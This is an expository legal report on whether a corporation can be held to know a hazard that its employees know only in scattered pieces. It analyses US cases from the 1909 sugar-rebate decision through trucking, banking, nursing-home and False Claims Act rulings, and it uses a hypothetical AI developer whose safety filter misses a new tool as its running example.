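# Whether a corporation can know a hazard that no single employee knows

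## What it means to say that a company knew

Liability for many crimes and civil wrongs depends on what the defendant knew. A corporation learns through the people who work for it, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the corporation's. This is hardest when different employees each know some of the facts that reveal a danger but never compare them. Some American courts apply the collective knowledge doctrine, the rule that a corporation knows the sum of what its employees learn within the scope of their work, even if no one employee knows it all. Other courts limit or reject the rule, and philosophers disagree about whether a group can believe something that none of its members believes.

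Suppose a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is preparing a release. Its evaluation team, which tests what the model can do, knows that the model can carry out a dangerous task if it has a certain tool (a separate program that the model can operate). The product team knows that the tool ships on Monday. The safeguards team knows that the safety filter, the software meant to catch dangerous requests and answers, does not check what passes through the tool. Together, these facts mean that from Monday users can have the model carry out the dangerous task without the filter stopping it. Nobody at the company knows all three facts. Suppose also that it is an offence to release a model knowing that it is in this condition.

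After an accident people would probably say that "the company knew", but they say that of at least four different situations:

- Each team holds its own fact and nobody has the whole, as in the case just described.
- A junior engineer happens to sit in on all three teams' meetings and works out the hazard, but no manager ever hears of it.
- Managers suspect that the filter has a gap and cancel the test that would confirm it.
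- Nobody has tried the model with the tool or looked at what the filter covers, though a few days of ordinary testing would have turned up everything.

This report is about cases where several teams each know part of a hazard but no one knows all of it. The law has more settled ways of dealing with an engineer who knows of a hazard and says nothing, managers who don't ask, and tests that were never run. Its treatment of those cases shows what is peculiar about scattered facts.

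### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers use the term *mens rea* for the state of mind that an offence requires. In 2021 the plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* listed four such states in descending order of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The standard definitions come from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute of 1962 that many American states have drawn on. Federal criminal statutes have no uniform definitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), and federal courts sometimes turn to the code. Congress also often uses a fifth term, "willfully", which it does not define consistently.

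These definitions describe one person's mind. We can apply them to the example by imagining a release manager who decides whether to ship the tool, and varying what that manager has noticed.

| State of mind | What it requires | In the example, the release manager |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | never wonders whether the filter covers the new tool, though any careful manager would have asked |
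| Recklessness | Noticing such a risk and disregarding it | realises that the filter may well miss the tool, and ships anyway |
| Knowledge | Awareness that a fact is so, or that a result is practically certain | has read all three teams' notes, understands what they add up to, and ships |
| Wilfulness | In one common federal sense, awareness that the conduct is unlawful | also knows that the law forbids a release in this condition |
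| Intent | A conscious aim to bring the result about | ships so that somebody will carry out the dangerous task |

Under the code, negligence and recklessness both require a gross departure from proper conduct, but only recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a customer at a rooftop restaurant who sets a glass on the ledge, and the glass later falls on someone below. The customer was reckless if aware of a substantial risk that the glass would fall, and negligent if unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have seen.

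Of these mental states, wilfulness has the least settled meaning. Foster (2021) finds in *Mens Rea*, a survey of federal law for Congress, that courts read "wilfully" in some statutes as little more than "knowingly", but in tax cases require that the defendant knew the specific legal duty. Under the *Model Penal Code*, knowledge is enough unless the legislature plainly wanted to require more.

For the three teams, the important distinction is between negligence and knowledge. Foster notes that negligence is rarely enough for a federal crime, although some pollution offences are an exception. Describing a careless failure as knowledge may therefore turn conduct that was not a crime into a serious crime. According to The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, Justice Elena Kagan reasoned in *Borden* that reckless and negligent people are less culpable because they show insufficient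 concern about a risk of injury. That description fits a firm whose teams did not talk to each other better than "knowing" does.

Every federal appeals circuit accepts that wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact one suspects to be true, can count as knowledge. Foster writes that the defendant must usually believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Foster's example is a driver who smells dryer sheets, suspects that they mask the odour of drugs in the trunk, and claims not to have known what was there. The managers who cancelled the test are in much the same position. But if nobody tested the model with the tool and nobody suspected anything, a prosecutor could show negligence at most.

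### The sugar rebates and the rule of imputation

A company has none of these mental states until a court attributes one to it. Courts usually do this by imputation, which means treating an employee's act or state of mind as the corporation's own. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909).

For most of 1904, the railroad's published rate for shipping sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its general traffic manager and assistant traffic manager agreed by letter with an agent of the sugar refiners that a Detroit dealer would in effect pay 18 cents. The railroad collected the full rate and refunded the difference when the agent sent in a claim. The managers wanted to keep the dealer from shipping by water. The Elkins Act, a federal statute of 1903, made such rebates a crime and provided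 that an act by a carrier's employee within the scope of employment was also the act of the carrier. A jury convicted the assistant manager and the railroad, and the trial court fined the assistant manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

The railroad objected that neither its directors nor its stockholders had authorized any crime, and that a fine would punish innocent stockholders for what others had done. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected these objections. Employers already had to pay damages for wrongs their agents committed within the scope of their employment, even against express orders, and the justices thought it "only a step farther" to impose a criminal penalty on the same basis. For offences that consist of purposely doing what a statute prohibits, they saw no good reason why corporations should not be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents". They also argued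 that the government had been unable to enforce the rebate laws while only individuals faced punishment, because the corporations kept the benefit.

The resulting rule is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* gives its two conditions: the employee acted within the scope of their duties, and intended at least in part to benefit the corporation. Both are easy to meet. The department cites a case in which a company argued that the guilty employee of its subsidiary had acted only out of personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that his advancement depended on the company's doing well. The company need not have profited, and it may be prosecuted even if it had a policy against the conduct.

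This rule is broad, but it does not cover the AI developer. In the sugar case, the traffic managers knew the published rate, had agreed to the secret one and arranged for the payments. Each therefore had the full state of mind that the offence required, and the court only had to attribute it to the company. No employee at the AI developer has such a state of mind. Different employees hold true beliefs about a test result, a shipping date and a gap in a filter, and each belief is innocent on its own.

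*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) explains that courts that apply only respondeat superior require the prosecution to find a single employee with all the knowledge needed for conviction. These courts do not combine the evaluation team's fact with the product team's and the safeguards team's to conclude that the company knew all three. Combining them takes a further rule, such as the one a federal appeals court endorsed in 1987 in the Bank of New England case.

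The junior engineer who sat in on all the meetings may change the result, because rank does not matter under the federal rule. Diamantis describes courts as imputing any mental state of any single employee, once the conditions of scope and benefit are met. Foster words the rule more narrowly, referring to the mens rea of the employee who engages in the prohibited conduct. On that wording, an engineer who understood the hazard but had no part in the release might not be enough. The *Model Penal Code* is stricter still. For most serious offences, it requires that a director or "high managerial agent" authorized, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. Critics object that people this senior often know the least about daily operations.

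### Liability and blame

A corporation can be liable without deserving blame. Dervan (2020), in *Corporate Criminal Liability, Moral Culpability, and the Yates Memo*, remarks on the "extreme ease" with which criminal liability attaches to corporations, and attributes it partly to the rule's origin in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Compensating an injury means deciding who should bear the loss, and there are good reasons for putting it on the business that gained from the activity. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in 1909 that an employer can be liable in tort without having shared in its agent's malice or fraud. But a criminal conviction usually carries condemnation, which a company may not deserve for one disobedient employee's act if it trained its staff well and forbade the conduct.

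A company can be liable when there is little to blame it for, and it can also escape conviction for a knowing offence when it is plainly to blame. If an executive at the AI developer, worried about prosecution, had ordered the evaluation and safeguards teams to stop sharing their findings, most people would blame the company for what followed. Yet no employee would know what both teams had found, and the doctrine of wilful blindness might not help the prosecution either. Diamantis points out that the doctrine covers people who keep themselves ignorant, whereas this executive kept others ignorant.

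### Having the information without the knowledge

Diamantis traces much of the trouble to a confusion between information and knowledge. In Diamantis's example, someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to say whether the total reaches five dollars, but most people don't know the answer until they add the amounts and get $4.94. Information, in this usage, is what a person or a firm has available to work with, while knowledge requires that somebody has worked out what it implies.

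Philosophers mostly require something like justified true belief for knowledge, so a lucky guess does not count. On Diamantis's reading, criminal law requires only true belief or an equally blameworthy state of mind, which is why wilful blindness qualifies. The three teams do not meet even this looser standard, because nobody at the company believes or suspects that the model will be able to carry out the dangerous task unchecked from Monday.

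Pooling what employees know does not by itself establish that the company knew of the hazard. Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, distinguishes two things that pooling might mean. A court might credit the company only with each fact that some employee knows. The AI developer would then know about the test result, the shipping date and the filter, but not about the hazard, which is a conclusion from those facts. Or the court might also credit the company with whatever follows from the facts. The developer would then know of the hazard, but this approach has no natural limit, because endless conclusions follow from any body of information and no person or firm draws them all. An engineer with the three notes side by side would probably see the hazard in a minute, but in a company with thousands of employees and millions of documents, finding the right three notes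 is most of the work.

If the law requires one employee who knows everything, it rewards companies for keeping information scattered. Any audit that brings the facts together gives someone knowledge that could convict the firm, while a firm that never combines them is harder to convict but more likely to harm people. The argument that companies have a reason to scatter facts is stronger than the evidence that they do it on purpose. Diamantis relies largely on other scholars' accounts and on a 1988 survey in which California district attorneys reported that the difficulty of pinpointing individual intent discouraged them from charging corporations. The survey is evidence of prosecutors' reluctance, but it reveals very little about companies' motives. The problem can arise without bad motives, however, because dividing up work also divides up knowledge. A worker on a car assembly line can do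 the job well without knowing how to build a car.

If the law instead adds together what all employees know, it may convict a firm of a knowing crime because information did not pass between them. Diamantis gives the example of a gas pipeline that explodes because its operators did not meet minimum safety standards. Office staff knew the standards, field staff knew how the pipeline was running, and no working channel connected them. A technical fault that nobody could have detected might have blocked the channel. Alternatively, executives might have seen the need for one and thought it too expensive, or one of them might have shut it down to limit the company's criminal exposure. Requiring a single employee who knew would acquit the company in all three cases, even if an executive had shut the channel down. The company would be convicted in all three, even if the fault was undetectable, if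 the law added up all the facts and their implications.

A rule of the second kind would also push companies to collect and process far more information than is useful, and at some point this would cost more than the harm it prevents. Diamantis proposes a middle course that considers how much it would have cost to put the facts together and whether comparable firms would have done so. Without a limit like this, the AI developer would be guilty of a knowing release even if the safeguards team had written to the other two on Friday and the mail server had lost the message.

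## How courts add employees' knowledge together

The collective knowledge doctrine grew out of prosecutions of American trucking companies. Federal regulations limited how long a driver could spend at the wheel and required every driver to keep a daily log, which the company had to collect. A company that broke these rules "knowingly and willfully" committed a crime. In the cases that later courts relied on, the companies argued that they had not known about the violations.

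### False logs and tired drivers

An early example is *Inland Freight Lines v. United States* (1951), decided by the Tenth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court. Prosecutors accused a carrier of keeping false logs. One charge concerned a driver who recorded only driving and rest on a day when, according to the prosecutors, he also did six hours of other work. At the company's offices, one employee knew what was in the logs and another knew what was in reports that contradicted them, but nobody knew of the conflict. The court attributed both employees' knowledge to the company and cited the sugar-rebate case of 1909. In that case, however, each manager had known everything that mattered, so it does not establish that a company also knows what none of its employees has worked out.

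The court nevertheless reversed the conviction. The Tenth Circuit explained when the case returned that the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that negligence, or a failure to check certain documents, could count as knowing and wilful conduct. A second jury convicted the company on three counts. The Fifth Circuit's *Steere Tank Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1964) later cited the 1951 decision for the principle that a company committed no crime if it failed, through mere negligence or accident, to require proper logs.

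The clearest example of facts split between employees is the District of Minnesota's *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc* (1971). Sawyer used about 300 drivers a day and received about 9,000 logs a month. Some drivers had written that they were off duty, or somewhere else, at times when state officials were citing them, mostly for overweight loads. The company learned of each citation, and several times it telegraphed a bail bond, or paid the fine and deducted it from the driver's pay. But different employees handled the citations and the logs. Anyone who had compared a citation with the driver's log for that day would have seen that the log was false.

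Congress had limited driving hours because an exhausted truck driver endangers everyone else on the road, and logs were the only practical way to enforce the limit. A false log could hide a violation. According to the company, neither group of employees knew what the other was doing. The judge held that what each employee knew was the company's knowledge. He accepted that negligence might not be enough for a conviction, but found that the company had actual knowledge of the falsity "to be gleaned from its own records". Diamantis uses the term "information" for facts that somebody still has to glean.

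Sawyer's managers had a reason to check the company's logs. In 1967 a government inspector told the president and the safety director that he had found logs he believed to be false. When he raised the matter again in 1970, he was told that checking the logs would cost too much. The judge relied on the earlier warning in finding that the company had acted wilfully, and fined it $200 on each of eight counts. The appeal judges in *United States v. Sawyer Transport Inc* (1972) agreed that the evidence established guilty knowledge.

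Courts also cite the Eighth Circuit's *Riss Company v. United States* (1958) for the collective knowledge doctrine, but that case didn't require combining what different employees knew. The regulations allowed ten hours of driving in 24, and Riss's drivers handed in logs that openly recorded as many as fifteen and a half. Jane Rulon, the log clerk at the St. Louis terminal, was supposed to report such violations to her supervisor and list them on a form for headquarters in Kansas City. She did neither, for reasons that never emerged. A clerk in Kansas City later received the logs and checked whether drivers had filled them in correctly, but never compared them with Rulon's forms. No one at the company admitted to knowing of the violations before the prosecution began.

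Riss had an elaborate safety programme, which included sending 18 of its best drivers to the University of Kansas for training and running patrol cars to stop its trucks and inspect their logs. The court still upheld the conviction, with fines of $3,350 on fourteen counts. It reasoned that "the means were present" for the company to detect the violations, and inferred from their number over four months that the company was indifferent to its duty. This reasoning is closer to punishing neglect than to adding up employees' knowledge. It is also much broader, because a company has the means to discover much that no employee knows even in part.

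### The sick driver at Winchester

The most quoted statement of the doctrine comes from the Western District of Virginia's *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.* (1974). The case concerned a rule that a carrier could not "require or permit" anyone to drive when too sick to do so safely. In 1972, T.I.M.E.-D.C. was losing money to absenteeism at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia, and began sending drivers who called in sick a letter about an unexcused absence. A doctor's note would cancel the letter, but the company explained the policy only by word of mouth. The drivers and a dispatcher later disagreed about whether he had mentioned the note.

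On the afternoon of 21 October, the wife of a driver named Carlton Brown phoned the dispatcher, George Giles, to say that her husband had an ear infection and would not be working. Giles told her about the letter. Just before six Brown rang back and, by his own account, reached another dispatcher, Joe Zimmerman, who put him back on the schedule. Between them, Giles and Zimmerman knew that Brown was ill and that he was going to drive. Brown left for Knoxville that night, but after 110 miles he stopped, vomited and realised he could not go on. A hospital treated him for an inner-ear infection.

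The judge ruled that a company cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single employee received all the information and grasped what it meant. The law considers the company "to have acquired the collective knowledge of its employees". He convicted the company and fined it $100.

The verdict depended more on what the company knew about the effects of its own policy than on how the facts were divided between the two dispatchers. Six weeks earlier, another driver's wife had called to say that her husband had hurt his back, and he had then asked to return to the schedule. Giles took both calls, so one employee had both facts, yet the judge acquitted the company on that count. Between the two incidents, the drivers' union filed a grievance about the letters. The judge thought that the company could not clearly have known before the grievance that its policy might push sick drivers into working,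 but that afterward it could no longer take a driver's word that he was fit.

The prosecution also had to prove wilfulness, which had a weak meaning in these cases. The judge used a definition that the U.S. Supreme Court had approved in 1938, taken from an older case about livestock on trains. Under it, a carrier acts wilfully if it deliberately disregards a statute or is "plainly indifferent to its requirements". The judge considered it sufficient that the company had left compliance almost entirely to its drivers.

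Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, argue in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that such precedents have little bearing on most federal corporate crime. They point out that the companies had a positive legal duty, that courts read "willfully" to include indifference, and that the facts suggested deliberate disregard of the rules and not just a mistake. The inspector's warning to Sawyer and the union's grievance support the last point. Riss is a weaker example, since the only sign of disregard was the number of violations.

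### Thirty-one withdrawals

The trucking companies faced small fines, but in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit applied the doctrine to a felony with a maximum fine of $500,000. Federal law required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. A bank committed the felony if it wilfully failed to report as part of a pattern of violations involving more than $100,000 in a year.

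James McDonough withdrew large sums from corporate accounts at the bank's Prudential branch several times a month. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he made out two to four cheques to cash, each for less than $10,000, and presented them together to one teller, who handed him a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

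The bank argued that each cheque was a separate transaction. The court disagreed, because the Treasury's regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency and each visit involved only one transfer. A teller who counted out the money therefore knew the amount. The only thing the teller might not have known was that the law required a report when the customer used several small cheques instead of one large one.

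The First Circuit stressed that McDonough dealt with one teller at one branch on each visit, and contrasted him with customers who went to several branches or banks. Some later accounts get this wrong. Diamantis writes that individual tellers separately cashed cheques that exceeded the limit only when added together. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, also writes that the customer used a different teller for each sum, so that no teller knew the total.

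The case would have been much more like that of the three teams at the AI developer if McDonough had collected the money in separate visits to different branches. The court declined to decide whether the bank would have had to report such withdrawals. By then, the Treasury had changed its regulations to require banks to combine a customer's transactions over a day, but only if the bank "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person. Unlike McDonough's withdrawals, payments of $5,500 each by two tellers at different branches would raise the question of whose knowledge counts.

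### Two routes to knowledge and two to wilfulness

The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew of its duty to report if any one employee had learned of it in the course of their work. She added that the bank's knowledge was also the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their employment. If Employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". This instruction let jurors add together employees' partial knowledge of a legal rule, whereas the three teams at the AI developer know different facts about a product.

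For wilfulness, too, the judge gave the jury two possible grounds. Jurors could find that the bank had acted wilfully if an employee, acting within the scope of the job, wilfully failed to do what was needed to file a report. They could also find it if the failure to file resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". On that second ground, they were to consider the bank's efforts to inform its staff of the law and check their compliance, its policies and how it carried them out, and its response to information it received later. On 7 August 1984, for instance, the bank learned that McDonough was under investigation, and the branch manager and head teller were told that his withdrawals were reportable. The bank could still have reported the 31 July withdrawal on time, but it did not.

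Jurors could combine what the bank's employees knew, but they still had to find either that one person acted wilfully or that the bank was grossly indifferent. They could not infer a guilty purpose from several employees' innocent knowledge, which would have required a stronger claim, known as collective intent.

They also heard evidence that individual employees knew everything that mattered. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she had learned from Patricia Murphy, a head teller, that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. Wong said Murphy once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". Head tellers and branch managers were mainly responsible for these reports. A May 1983 memo had told them to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the duty with Murphy and the other head teller, Carol Orlandella.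 Employees speculated that McDonough was a bookie and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid a report.

Even so, the jury acquitted Murphy and Orlandella of aiding the offence, and acquitted McDonough too. Diamantis says the employees were acquitted because none of them knew both the legal limit and that the withdrawals exceeded it. The First Circuit gave no such explanation, and wrote that both head tellers knew the nature of the withdrawals and the bank's filing obligations. An acquittal means that the prosecution did not prove its charge beyond reasonable doubt, so it does not establish what Murphy or Orlandella knew.

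Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the court seemingly upheld the conviction because of Murphy's own wilfulness, which would make it an ordinary application of respondeat superior. This is plausible but incomplete, since Wong described only one occasion and the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. The court also reasoned that employees had so many grounds for suspicion that the jury could have seen their failure even to ask about reporting as flagrant indifference. The opinion does not record which basis the jury relied on, but the evidence about Wong and the head tellers could have established the bank's knowledge without adding employees' knowledge together. The case is therefore better authority for what a judge may tell a jury than for convicting a company in which no single employee had the required knowledge, and later courts have limited it on that ground.

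### The argument from compartmentalization

The bank objected that the instruction on combined knowledge allowed the jury to convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". It argued that a company does not know something if one part of the company knows half of it and another part knows the other half.

The First Circuit replied that a corporation's acts are the acts of its employees, and that the law already attributes to it what each of them learns on the job. The court reasoned that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing an operation into smaller tasks. A corporation's knowledge of the operation is therefore the sum of what the people doing those tasks know, even if the people doing one task don't know about another. Because the bank was compartmentalized like all large corporations, the court considered the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

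This argument is partly right. A shopkeeper who works alone cannot excuse a breach by saying that the facts were in two different notebooks, and it would be odd if a company gained that excuse by hiring a second person to keep one of them. Because the company chose to divide the work and benefits from doing so, it can reasonably be expected to make its employees compare notes, and it is negligent if it doesn't. But this does not establish that the company knew what the notes implied. The argument would also justify the same instruction against every large company, however well its employees communicate.

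The court relied on the jury instructions about wilfulness to address the danger of convicting the bank for carelessness. It said that the instructions, taken as a whole, had directed the jury not to convict for accidental, mistaken or inadvertent failures. This protection was weaker than it sounds, because the court accepted flagrant indifference as sufficient after first saying that the offence required a specific intent to commit the crime. It based that acceptance on Supreme Court decisions about other regulatory statutes.

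All the trucking offences also required wilfulness, so a court could not convict a company in any of these cases merely by adding up what its employees knew. The imagined offence of releasing a model *knowing* that it is in a dangerous condition does not require wilfulness. If a court applied the same instruction to the AI developer, and also treated the company as knowing what the three facts imply, adding up the employees' knowledge would be enough to prove the company's state of mind.

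### Reading the cases as wilful blindness

Many legal scholars have supported the bank's objection. Diamantis quotes Martin Weinstein and Patricia Bennett Ball, who wrote in 1994 that the decision allows prosecutors to charge corporations with crimes that employees committed only negligently or recklessly. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein made a similar complaint in their 1997 article *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*.

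Hagemann and Grinstein did not think the courts had really adopted such a rule. According to Elliott, they called the broadest version of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story". They pointed out that the tellers in the Bank of New England case may well have known they were breaking the law. On their reading, that case and its predecessors implicitly allowed courts to combine employees' knowledge only where the company had been wilfully blind.

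Much of the evidence fits this reading. An inspector had told Sawyer's managers that drivers were falsifying logs, and the managers objected to the cost of checking. The bank's employees suspected that McDonough was evading the reporting rule but did not ask whether they should report him. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer knowledge from conscious avoidance. Riss is harder to explain this way, since the company had a large safety programme and nobody admitted to suspecting anything. The dispatchers at Winchester did not avoid learning of Brown's illness either, because his wife had told one of them about it.

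The courts' reasoning fits Hagemann and Grinstein's reading less well. The judge in the Winchester case took the earlier decisions to mean that a company knows of a violation if it had the means to detect it, whether or not anyone suspected. Plain indifference is also a lower standard than wilful blindness, because a company can be indifferent without suspecting anything. Hagemann and Grinstein's reading is more convincing as an explanation of why most of these companies deserved some blame than as a statement of the rule the courts applied.

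Elliott objects that reading these cases as wilful blindness is contradictory. A wilfully blind person avoids acquiring knowledge, but in these cases the employees already have the knowledge and nobody has put it together. If we treat the corporation as a single entity that knows whatever its employees know, we have to say that it both knows exactly what it is doing wrong and is avoiding finding out.

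This objection succeeds only if one assumes that the corporation already knows what its employees' separate facts imply. Sawyer had both the logs and the citations in its files, but its managers could still avoid finding out which logs were false. A corporation can have information and decline to work out what it means, just as a person can leave bank statements unopened.

Elliott's practical worry is harder to answer. If one manager suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, a court can apply the ordinary doctrine of wilful blindness and impute that manager's knowledge to the company, without combining what different employees knew. But if the company's structure kept the facts apart and no individual avoided learning them, a court that insists on wilful blindness must either infer it from loose evidence about corporate culture or find the company not liable. Elliott would have courts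 examine the firm's internal controls instead.

None of the AI developer's three teams suspected the hazard, so on Hagemann and Grinstein's reading a court could not combine what the teams knew. To convict the developer of a knowing release, a prosecutor would need the court to accept the broad version of the doctrine, which Hagemann and Grinstein believed no court had truly adopted.

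## Where courts refuse to add

Few courts have accepted the broad version of the doctrine. In 2010 the highest court of Massachusetts reviewed the federal cases and found that most judges who had considered the question required at least one employee to have the necessary mental state. Sorting the decisions by the mental state the law required makes them easier to reconcile. Judges have sometimes pooled employees' knowledge when an offence requires only knowledge, but they have mostly refused when it requires recklessness, fraud or wilfulness.

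### The deleted bracelet order

The Massachusetts case, *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010, opinion by Justice Cowin), concerned a death at a nursing home in Acton. Julia McCauley, who had brain damage and dementia, had lived there since 1996. In 1999 staff found her in her wheelchair between the two sets of front doors. A doctor ordered that she always wear a WanderGuard, a bracelet that set off an alarm and briefly locked the doors if she came near them. A nurse had to check the bracelet every night and tick a box on her treatment sheet. At the start of each month, two nurses were supposed to check the sheets independently against the doctors' orders.

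In January 2004 the director of nursing asked an administrative employee to "clean up" the treatment sheets. The employee misunderstood and deleted many of the doctors' orders, including the one for McCauley's bracelet. Two nurses reviewed her sheet in February without noticing the deletion. Only one reviewed it in March, and nobody did in April. On the night of 16 April her unit was short of staff, and a substitute nurse who did not know her took over. He checked for a bracelet only if the treatment sheet listed one. Shortly before seven the next morning, an aide wheeled her to the nurses' station near the entrance. A few minutes later McCauley went out through both sets of doors without a bracelet, fell down eight steps and died of her injuries.

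A grand jury indicted the company that ran the home for involuntary manslaughter and for neglecting a resident. Prosecutors charged no employee and instead proposed to combine what several of them had known and done. McCauley's regular nurses knew that she needed the bracelet, and other employees knew that she tended to try to leave. A nursing supervisor, Gayle Edwards, allegedly knew that the order was missing from the sheet and did not have it restored. The prosecutors also wanted to include the deletion itself and the substitute's failure to check. The company did not concede these facts, and Edwards denied knowing about the deletions when she reviewed the sheets.

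Before trial, the judge asked the appeal courts whether Massachusetts law allowed this theory, and the answer was no. Involuntary manslaughter in the state requires wanton or reckless conduct, which means disregarding a high likelihood of harm. A person whose simple negligence causes a death is not guilty of the crime, and Cowin reasoned that the same must be true when several people are negligent. The court called it "illogical" to treat their combined negligence as recklessness by the company. It also saw a due process problem, because the company would suffer the stigma of a conviction although nobody in it had been as culpable as the crime requires. The company said that a conviction would also have ended its Medicare and Medicaid licences, and with them its whole business.

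This reasoning refutes the idea that enough careless acts make a reckless one, but it only partly answers the argument for pooling what employees knew. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a court that pooled the staff's knowledge could find that the home knew a patient who tried to leave had no order for a bracelet. But recklessness also requires disregarding the risk, and a person cannot disregard a risk he has not noticed. The substitute nurse failed to check for the bracelet because he did not know that McCauley needed one. The court's rule therefore requires the employee who acts, or fails to act, to have the guilty state of mind at that moment.

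The ruling did not end the prosecution. Another judge had already found enough evidence about Edwards to let the case go forward on her conduct alone, under respondeat superior. If it were a crime to release a dangerous model recklessly, a Massachusetts prosecutor could not prove recklessness by combining the three teams' notes. But it might be enough to prove that one safeguards manager suspected that the filter missed the new tool and approved the release anyway.

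### When the offence requires only knowledge

The prosecutors in the nursing-home case relied on the Bank of New England decision. The Massachusetts court distinguished it as a case about a federal regulatory offence, for which the mental state was "essentially only the requirement of knowledge". That left open the possibility of pooling employees' knowledge for crimes that require nothing more. In 2011 the state's Appeals Court allowed this in *Commonwealth v. Springfield Terminal Railway Co.*, which concerned a failure to report a diesel spill to environmental officials. Under that decision, prosecutors may prove a company's knowledge by adding up what its employees know if the offence is a statutory crime unknown to the common law and requires knowledge but not intent or recklessness.

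The second condition explains why pooling employees' knowledge could not make the nursing home guilty of neglect. Neglect of a resident was also a crime created by the legislature, but it covered only people who acted "knowingly and wilfully". The first condition is harder to justify, because it rules out pooling for manslaughter and other old offences even though a crime's age is a poor guide to its seriousness.

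*Commonwealth vs. Martins Maintenance, Inc.* (2022), an Appeals Court opinion by Justice Blake, illustrates the difficulty because the crime was labour trafficking. According to the evidence before the grand jury, Fernando Roland, a janitor for a family-owned cleaning company, forced two immigrant women to do his work at night and took their passports. One of them, a 22-year-old from Senegal, had $20 to $25 left after Roland deducted rent and transport from what he gave her. A 2011 Massachusetts statute makes it a crime to force others to work or to knowingly profit from it.

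The court would not impute Roland's crime to the company in the ordinary way, because he was a low-level employee with no authority to bring in other workers. But company records showed that he had clocked in at one site from another location 41 times, and at two sites at once at least 14 times. His direct supervisor, Brandon Araujo, made surprise visits, found him with the women, and thought he was "subbing people in and out". Another supervisor, Juvenio Silva, met the younger woman three times, knew she was not the employee whose name she was using, and told her to work under someone else's name. The court pooled this knowledge and reinstated the charges.

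Together, these facts show that a janitor was passing off other people's work as his own, but not that any supervisor knew about the passports or the women's pay. Blake relied on wilful blindness to fill this gap, noting that Araujo had taken no action because management just wanted the buildings cleaned. One employee, Roland, did know everything. The company argued that a court should not charge it with the knowledge of an employee who was defrauding it, and the court replied that what Araujo and Silva knew would be enough in any case.

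The decision therefore supports pooling less strongly than it first appears to. The court was deciding only whether there was probable cause to bring charges, which takes far less evidence than a conviction. The company's managers also had many reasons to be suspicious, unlike the AI developer's three teams. A prosecutor in Massachusetts could still cite the rule against the developer if the legislature made it a crime to knowingly release a dangerous model, because that crime would be new and require only knowledge.

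### The collective pool

Federal courts have been less willing to pool employees' knowledge in cases about fraud on the government. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. One might expect courts to accept pooling more readily here than elsewhere, because the claim is civil and the Act defines "knowingly" broadly. The definition covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and it requires no proof of specific intent to defraud.

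The leading case is *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), decided by the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia in an opinion by Judge Tatel. The company (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling slightly radioactive material, and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. In October 1999 a member of the public alleged at a commission meeting that SAIC had such conflicts. SAIC turned out to be working for two companies on a project to clean up government buildings in Tennessee, where contaminated metal was to be recycled. One of its vice presidents also sat on the board of a trade association that campaigned for national recycling standards.

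SAIC argued that it had reasonably concluded that there was no conflict, because the commission had no authority over work at that site. The trial judge gave jurors two ways to find that SAIC had acted knowingly. They could find that one employee had known of a conflict that contradicted SAIC's statements, or had been deliberately or recklessly ignorant of it. Or they could combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information" and find that SAIC had acted knowingly if the pool gave a "reasonably complete picture" of the false claims.

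The jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted sixty false claims and made seventeen false statements, and the judge entered judgment for about $6.5 million. The jury awarded $78 for the breach of contract itself, so almost all of the money depended on the finding about what SAIC knew.

The appeals court upheld the $78 but ordered a new trial on the false claims. Tatel objected that the instruction would make SAIC liable even if no one person knew of both the commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. A simple failure of communication could then count as knowing fraud. The instruction also treated the knowledge of thousands of ordinary employees like that of senior officers. The trial judge had separately warned the jury that negligence was not enough, but the appeals court thought pooling allowed jurors to punish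 "negligence or mistake by another name".

The court also answered the First Circuit's argument that large companies would otherwise escape liability by dividing up knowledge. It said Congress had dealt with that problem in 1986, when it extended the Act to deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A Senate committee had complained of "ostrich-like" conduct by corporate officers who insulated themselves from what their subordinates were doing. The government may be able to establish either state of mind by proving that a contractor's structure kept the company from learning that its claims were false, but the company is not liable if the government can prove neither.

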